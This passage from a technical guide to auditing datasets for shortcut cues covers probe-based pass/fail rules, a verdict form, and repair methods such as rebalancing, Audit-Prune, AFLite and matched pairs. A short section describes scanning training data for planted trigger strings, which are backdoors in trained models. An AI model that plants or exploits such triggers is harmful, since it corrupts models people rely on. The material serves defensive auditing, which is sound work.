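The check on new groups is the most relevant to shortcuts, because a model that has learned patterns specific to one school will do badly at another. Datasets also failed this check more often than any other. But a failure can have other causes. Entrance Exam failed with the linear model, while a random forest, a more flexible method, had an R² of 0.322 on new groups. Ma and Zhang think the linear model probably overfitted. UCI Student has only two schools, which may be very different from each other.

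The xAPI-Edu result shows that testers should investigate failures as well as passes. The dataset's R² on new groups was originally −2.03 because the data had a column for each topic, and the held-out topic's column never varied in training. Removing those columns raised R² to 0.484 and the grade from mostly passing to strong. Ma and Zhang made the same correction to Entrance Exam and UCI Student, which still failed, so they didn't single out xAPI-Edu.

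Counting passes can hide a serious failure. UCI Student is "mostly passing", although its linear model does worse at a new school than predicting the average for every student. A buyer who plans to use the model at new schools should fail the dataset for that reason alone.

The audit also records some uncertain results as failures. Higher Ed beat the shuffled labels in 73% of 30 splits, and the interval, 54% to 88%, includes the 80% cut-off. MM-TBA failed the check on new groups, which nobody could run because the dataset's builders recorded no groups. Both results would be inconclusive under the three-way rule.

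None of the four checks would catch a leaked label, because it predicts well in every split and group. OULAD's features include assessment scores, and its label is whether the student passed. Ma and Zhang acknowledge that the close relationship between the scores and the label partly explains OULAD's high grade. They call their cut-offs informed defaults that nobody has yet calibrated on a large collection of datasets.

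### Objections to a pass or a fail

A builder can tune a dataset until it passes a particular probe. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. On the remaining 8,128, Haiku scored 20.4% without the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the selection, scored 51.5%.

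The tester should therefore keep at least one probe secret from the builder, preferably one based on a different model, and name every probe in the verdict. A pass then means only that those probes found no cue above the limit. The CMMD subset that scored 0.581 on image texture also passed a check on image size, but only because all the images were the same size. Both checks missed a nearly perfect leak in the same files. Toufah and colleagues later predicted the diagnosis from the serial number in the patient identifier with an AUC of 0.993, because the label file has long runs of patients with the same diagnosis. A model that sees only the images can't read that number, but nobody has tested whether anything in the images varies with it.

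Another objection is that a probe may have found a legitimate reason for the decision. In the same data, age alone predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.674, well above the limit. Toufah and colleagues had decided beforehand that age would never stop a study, because older patients are more likely to have cancer. Deciding this beforehand prevents a builder from declaring a feature legitimate after it has caused a failure.

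In the account dataset, a few customers may admit that their details won't match. Suppose there are 24 such messages and the probe gets them all right. Without them, the probe gets 672 of 1,176 decisions right, an accuracy of 0.571 with a lower bound of 0.548, and the result changes from a fail to inconclusive. Someone who knows the rule should therefore mark these messages before the probe runs, and the tester should report the score with and without them.

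A stronger probe can also reverse a pass, as GPT-5.6 did. Testers should start with probes that need little compute, because a stronger probe won't undo a confirmed cue. A pass from one of these early probes should only lead to a more demanding test. The last probe should be at least as capable as the model the buyer plans to train, and the pass should have a review date. When GPT-5.6 could see the remaining questions, it answered about 96% of them correctly, so its score as a probe may come from recognising which option is good law. The tester should therefore subtract the score the probe had before training, as in the Stress-Test.

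### A separate rule for rare strings

A planted trigger barely changes average accuracy, and an attacker chooses when to use it, so strings from the scan for rare triggers need their own rule:

- Fail, if inserting any string into new requests changes a trial model's decisions more often than a neutral string does, with the lower bound of the difference above 5 points. Also fail if the string's cases have labels that break the decision rule and the supplier can't explain them.
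- Inconclusive, if any suspicious string remains unexplained.
- Otherwise, record "no trigger found" instead of a pass, because these tests can miss triggers without a fixed wording.

The tester should also plant a trigger, such as a made-up code. If the code affects the trial model when it appears in 30 cases but not when it appears in six, the form should state that the test might miss a trigger that appears in fewer than 30 cases. The six account cases that share a reference string are still unexplained, so the result for rare strings is inconclusive.

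### The verdict form

The tester completes the first part before running any probe on the real labels. The entries are for the account dataset.

| Before testing | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 1,200 account requests, 600 approve and 600 escalate; version and file hash |
| Decision rule | Escalate when the message conflicts with the record |
| Intended use | Training a model that reads both |
| Legitimate clues in the message | The customer admits to a mismatch; list of marked messages attached |
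| Message-only probe | Fine-tuned language model, five folds, related messages kept together |
| Limit for the message-only probe | Accuracy of 0.55: pass at 631 correct or fewer, fail at 689 or more |
| Limit for shortcut sensitivity | 5 points, on 200 new requests |
| Reasons for the limits | Precaution for the probe; about 75 changed decisions a month for sensitivity |
| Planted cue | A phrase worth 0.60, which the probe must fail |
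| Probe withheld from the builder | Name and version, in a sealed file |

| After testing | Result | 95% bounds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cue | 0.59 | 0.567 and 0.613 | Found |
| Message-only probe | 0.58 | 0.557 and 0.603 | Fail |
| Removing "urgent" | 11 points | 6.7 and 15.3 | Fail |
| Decision stated in the first fifth of the reasoning | 38% of texts | No baseline from writers who hadn't seen the labels | Inconclusive |
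| Rare strings | One unexplained string, in six cases | Not applicable | Inconclusive |
| Whole dataset | Two failures, two unresolved | Not applicable | Fail |
| Changes to the plan after testing began | None | | |
| Tester, date and review date | | | |

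## Repairing a dataset that fails and testing it again

The account dataset failed the message-only probe and the test for sensitivity to "urgent". The early decisions in its reasoning and the rare string are still unresolved. No single repair fixes all four problems, because they are in different parts of the cases.

| Repair | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cases | A minority of cases carries most of the cue, and there are cases to spare | Losing easy or unusual cases that a model needs |
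| Rebalancing | The tester can name the cue and count it under each label | Leaving cues that nobody counted |
| Rewriting cases in matched pairs | A small change to the evidence reverses the decision | Wrong labels and traces of the edits |
| Regenerating the reasoning without showing the answer | The reasoning leaks the label, but the cases are sound | Losing cases the new writer gets wrong |
| Rebuilding the collection process | The process itself ties the cue to the label | Cost, and new cues |

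### Rebalancing the account dataset

"Urgent" appears in 135 escalate messages and 45 approve messages. The builder can make these numbers equal by randomly removing 90 of the 135 escalate messages. That leaves 510 escalate cases and 600 approve cases, so the builder also removes 90 approve cases that don't contain the word.

| Message | Escalate, before | Escalate, after | Approve, before | Approve, after |
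|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "urgent" | 135 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Doesn't contain it | 465 | 465 | 555 | 465 |
| Total | 600 | 510 | 600 | 510 |

The rule based on "urgent" alone now gets 45 + 465 = 510 of the 1,020 cases right, or half. The tester retrains the message-only probe with the same settings, and the probe gets 531 right, an accuracy of 0.52. The upper 95% bound is 0.546, which is below the limit of 0.55, so the probe result passes.

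The margin is only three answers, because a score of 535 would have been inconclusive. A builder who tried hundreds of random selections and kept the one with the lowest score could easily gain three answers by luck, so the builder should fix the selection before anyone runs the probe.

Adding cases instead of removing them would keep all the existing data. With 90 new approve messages that contain "urgent" and 90 new escalate messages that don't, the dataset would grow to 1,380 cases and the confidence interval would narrow. But every new message with "urgent" would have the label approve, so if the new messages differed in style from the old ones, a model could learn that difference instead.

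The builder could also delete the word from every message and keep all 1,200 cases, but other words in the same messages, such as "immediately", might still reveal the label. Ovcharov contrasts this kind of repair with removing whole cases, and cites as an example a study of 33,158 British employment tribunal claims in which researchers removed language that revealed the outcome. Predictions became only negligibly worse, which suggests that the claims contained other useful information.

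### Removing cases with Audit-Prune

Counting by hand works for one word, but a program has to choose the cases when several features combine. Namjoo and colleagues designed Audit-Prune for datasets that pair a right answer with a wrong one. The builder chooses a set of surface features and a target AUC, and then the program works in four steps:

1. **Score.** Fit a logistic regression to the features and score every pair by how strongly it supports the cues.
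2. **Remove.** Delete the pair with the highest score.
3. **Refit.** Fit the regression again to the remaining pairs and recalculate the cross-validated AUC. Return to step 1 if the AUC is still above the target.
4. **Add back.** Go through the deleted pairs and restore any that can return without raising the AUC above the target. Repeat until a full pass restores nothing.

The score of a pair is

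*b* = Σ |β| × |*d*|,

where β is the regression's weight for a feature and *d* is the difference between the right and wrong answers on that feature, in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the average pair. In TruthfulQA, true answers contain more negations on average. A pair whose true answer has two negations and whose false answer has none therefore gets a high score. A pair with more negations in the false answer adds nothing for that feature, because it weakens the cue.

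With a target AUC of 0.53, Audit-Prune cut TruthfulQA from 790 pairs to 476, including 89 restored in the last step, and lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528. Refitting was needed to reach the target, because a simpler version that scored the pairs once and deleted them in that order could not get the AUC below 0.583.

#### Comparison with AFLite

An older method, AFLite, doesn't need a list of features. *WinoGrande* (2019), a set of commonsense problems, introduced it, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested it more widely. AFLite converts each case into an embedding, trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and has each one predict the labels of the remaining cases. A case's score is the share of predictions for it that are right. AFLite deletes the highest-scoring cases and repeats the training and scoring until the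 dataset reaches a minimum size or too few cases score above a cut-off.

Namjoo and colleagues adapted AFLite to pairs and compared the two methods on subsets of the same size. They also measured how closely the ranking of 14 language models on each subset matched their ranking on the full benchmark, using a correlation that equals 1 when the rankings are identical.

| How they chose the 476 pairs | AUC from the six features | Agreement with the original ranking |
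|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |
| AFLite, average of six runs | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| At random, average of ten runs | 0.715 | 0.945 |

The AUC comparison is biased towards Audit-Prune, because the six features used to evaluate the result also guided its deletions. AFLite removes any case its classifiers predict easily, including cases that are easy for legitimate reasons. The table therefore shows that Audit-Prune is better at removing cues someone has already listed, but it doesn't show which method removes more of the unlisted cues.

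Audit-Prune changed the model ranking slightly more than the other methods did, but 4 of another 50 random subsets changed it even more. Some change may also be desirable, because a model that benefited from the cues should fall in the ranking.

The repair reduced coverage more than it changed the ranking. All 37 of TruthfulQA's categories still have at least one pair, but only 1 of 10 politics pairs and 3 of 16 nutrition pairs remain, compared with 78 of 100 in the general category of misconceptions. Anyone who wants to test a model's knowledge of nutrition would need the original pairs or new ones.

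#### The test with reversed cues

The stronger evidence for the repair comes from the 131 pairs written to reverse TruthfulQA's cues. The table gives the accuracy of the six-feature classifier and five of the nine language-model classifiers after training on different versions of the data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Classifier | All 790 pairs | Random 476 | Pruned 476 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
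| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| Six features only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first three improved sharply, while the two Qwen classifiers barely changed. Namjoo and colleagues suggest that most of the classifiers that didn't improve had already done well with the full data. That fits Qwen2.5-1.5B but not Qwen2.5-0.5B, which stayed close to guessing.

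The last row shows that pruning weakened the cues but did not eliminate them. The six-feature classifier still learned to associate negation and hedging with truth, and the reversed pairs exaggerate these features so much that even a slight preference for them makes the classifier get every pair wrong.

### Why removal needs a random comparison

Removing cases leaves the probe fewer to train on, which may lower its score even if the cue is as strong as before. A lower score alone therefore doesn't show that the repair worked. For comparison, the tester should also remove the same number of cases at random from each of several copies of the original dataset and run the same probe on each copy.

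For the account dataset, this means removing 90 escalate and 90 approve cases at random. "Urgent" would still be about three times as common in escalate messages, so the probe should still score about 0.58. If its score also fell to 0.52, the repaired dataset probably passed because it was smaller.

Le Bras and colleagues made this comparison after AFLite cut SNLI's training data from 550,000 sentence pairs to 92,000. The language model RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original data, 88.3% after training on a random subset of 92,000 pairs, and 62.6% on the filtered data. Most of the 30-point fall therefore came from which pairs AFLite removed. When given only the hypotheses, RoBERTa fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. RoBERTa scored 72.1% when the data was filtered only once with a single model, so filtering repeatedly with many models removed more of what made the data easy.

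#### Iterative Bias Pruning and VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues based Iterative Bias Pruning on the same loop, but their probe sees only the text of questions about pictures and videos:

1. Run the probe with cross-validation to score every question.
2. Remove a batch of the highest-scoring questions.
3. Run the probe again on the remaining questions, because removing some can make others more or less predictable.
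4. Stop after removing a set number of questions, or when no score is above a chosen threshold.

VSI-Bench-Debiased is a version of VSI-Bench made by hand, with separate filters for each type of question. For example, one filter used how close an object's size was to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%.

The researchers tested both versions with a video model that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. Its score without the video (the blind score) fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The blind score was bound to fall somewhat, because the filters targeted questions that are easy to guess. The gap between the two scores is more informative, since it measures how much the video helps. It grew from 12.4 to 16.7.

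| Questions removed from VSI-Bench | Gap between scores with and without video |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4 |
| 54% at random | 12.4 on average |
| 54% by Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| 54% by hand-written filters | 16.7 |

Removing questions at random left the gap unchanged, so the gap's growth depended on which questions the filters removed. However, the gap grew by more than three points for only two of the seven models tested, the two with the highest original blind scores. For one model it shrank by 0.5 points.

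The filters also changed what the benchmark measures, because they removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the result as a separate benchmark instead of a replacement. They did not rerun their stress test on it, and they recommend doing so before anyone releases a refined version.

On MMMU, where the stress test had found few learnable cues, the gap for one model rose from 6.7 to 7.5 after Iterative Bias Pruning removed 100 questions. When 100 questions were removed at random instead, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 over 1,000 trials, so the small rise is not evidence of a successful repair.

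### When deletion makes things worse

A dataset with weaker cues may still be worse for training if it is much smaller. Le Bras and colleagues compared models trained on all the data, an AFLite subset and a random subset of the same size. They tested the models on HANS, whose sentence pairs defeat simple rules about word overlap, and on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult and unusual photographs. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

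| Test | All training data | Random subset | AFLite subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in a different arrangement | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, one sentence contained in the other | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 20.6 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

Models trained on the AFLite subset did better than those trained on the random subset on all three tests. On HANS, they also did better than models trained on the full data, which had three times as many sentence pairs. But on ImageNet-A, the model trained on all the pictures did about twice as well as the one trained on the AFLite subset. A builder should therefore compare the repaired dataset with both the original and a random subset, using cases that resemble the intended use.

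Filtering can also remove genuinely easy cases, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. Human accuracy was 77.8% on the heavily filtered SNLI data, compared with 88.1% on the original. A model for account requests needs examples of ordinary conflicts as well as puzzling ones.

Shao reports that, in the artificial dataset modelled on HotpotQA, deleting the largest group of cases that a metadata check had rated high-risk increased the model's loss of accuracy on shifted data. Shao concludes that deletion is not enough when the shortcut is part of the process that produces the labels. The remaining labels still come from that process, so such a dataset needs new labels or a new collection process.

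### Rewriting cases in matched pairs

A builder can write a counterpart to each case with the opposite label instead of deleting cases. For the account dataset, the builder would pair every message with two records, one that agrees with it and one that conflicts. Any rule that uses only the message gives the same answer both times, so it is right exactly half the time. This removes every cue in the message alone, including those nobody has found.

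The tester has to keep both copies of a message in the same fold. Otherwise, a probe that memorized one copy's label in training will mislabel the other, and that alone could push its score below 50%. The tester also needs a record-only probe and an edit-only version, because rewriting can leave traces that reveal the label.

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, used matched pairs of logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and rules, and a model must decide whether a statement follows from them. To make a provable statement unprovable, their program removes facts or rules and adds others to keep the problem about as complex. To do the reverse, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. The table shows how strongly two simple features correlated with the label.

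| Feature | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the statement appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |

The correlations nearly disappeared in the combined data, but only because the rewritten problems had the opposite cues. A model that could tell the original problems from the rewritten ones could still use the cues in both. Vompa and Tammet also warn that more complex features still correlate with the label, and that a more powerful model could exploit them.

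Balancing one measure of complexity can leave another unbalanced. Earlier researchers had balanced unprovable problems by the number of steps in a backward search from the statement. This left the number of steps in a forward search from the facts heavily skewed towards low values, so a model could partly predict the label from a problem's complexity. Vompa and Tammet balanced the forward measure instead.

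The matched pairs improved accuracy on a different type of logic problem by about 7 to 9 points when combined with a training method that also taught the model to reason step by step. Without that method, the pairs still added about 8 points on larger problems with long proofs, but made no clear difference on problems with short proofs. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relied entirely on shortcuts may have nothing else to learn from once the shortcuts are removed.

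Rewritten text is harder to check than rewritten formal rules. When Namjoo and colleagues asked a language model for false answers that opened with a negation, it often wrote true answers, such as a denial that ostriches bury their heads. They had to rewrite the instructions, and only 131 of the 240 pairs in the batches they used passed all the checks. A builder should therefore have someone apply the decision rule to every rewritten case without seeing its intended label.

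A rewrite can also reverse a cue. Ovcharov tried rewriting the wrong options in the Ukrainian judges' examination, and accuracy without the questions fell to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low is also a defect, because a model can learn to avoid the options that look right. In the account dataset, removing 120 "urgent" escalate cases instead of 90 would turn the word into a cue for approval.

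### Regenerating the reasoning or rebuilding the collection

Removing cases does not fix reasoning that states the decision too early. The builder can fix it by having a new writer redo the reasoning from the message, the record and the rule, without seeing the label. In the mathematics experiment by Lee and colleagues, reasoning written this way avoided most of the damage caused by reasoning towards a known answer.

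The builder should regenerate all the texts, including those that don't state the decision early. If the builder replaced only the 456 that do, and most of those had the label escalate, the new writer's style would become a cue for escalation. When the new reasoning leads to a different decision from the label, someone should check which is right. Discarding every such case would remove many of the hardest ones, and showing the writer the label would bring back the original problem.

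If the cue comes from how the builder collected the cases, changing the collection process may take less work than repairing the dataset. For example, a builder who took approvals from one office and refusals from another should collect both from each office. The format of the cases can also prevent a leak. Ovcharov found that models did no better than chance on LEXam, another set of legal questions, when they saw only the answer options. Those options refer to statements in the question by number, such as "i and iii", so they contain no legal claims for a model to recognise.

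### Testing again with different probes

A repaired dataset is most likely to pass the probe that guided its repair. Ovcharov tested 18 other models on the examination questions that remained after filtering with Claude Haiku 4.5, again withholding the question text. Some models favour certain option letters, so Ovcharov subtracted the score each model would have got from that habit alone. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 29.2% mainly because it chose option A 92% of the time, and A was the most common right answer.

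After this correction, four models were still well above chance: GPT-5.6 by 26.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 24.0, GPT-5.4 by 10.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.1. The other 14 were at most 3.1 points above it. A tester who retested with one of those 14 would probably have concluded that the repair had worked.

Different kinds of probe also find different cases. Brown and colleagues used a language model to choose 200 questions to remove from VSI-Bench, and a simpler classifier with hand-made features to choose 1,000. Only 68 questions were on both lists. Retesting with both kinds gives a better chance of finding what the repair missed.

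For the account dataset, the tester can now open the sealed file and run the probe withheld from the builder. If the dataset fails and the builder uses the results for another repair, the next test needs a new withheld probe. The tester also has to train a new model on the repaired data and measure its sensitivity to "urgent" again. The word is now equally common under both labels, so the data no longer links it to either one, but the model may have learned such a link before this training.

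| Measurement | Original dataset | After removing 180 cases | Current verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message-only probe | 0.58 | 0.52, upper bound 0.546 | Pass |
| Probe withheld from the builder | Not run | Not yet run | Open |
| Sensitivity to "urgent" | 11 points | Needs a newly trained model | Open |
| Decision in the first fifth of the reasoning | 38% of texts | Needs new reasoning | Inconclusive |
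| Rare string | Six cases | About five cases expected to remain | Inconclusive |

One pass is not enough to clear the dataset, because the rare string may still be in it. If none of the string's six cases contains "urgent", they were among the 555 approve cases from which the builder removed 90. On average, five of the six would remain, and there is about a one-in-three chance that all six would. The builder should set aside the whole batch they came from until the supplier explains the string, because deleting only the six cases would leave in any other triggers from the same source.
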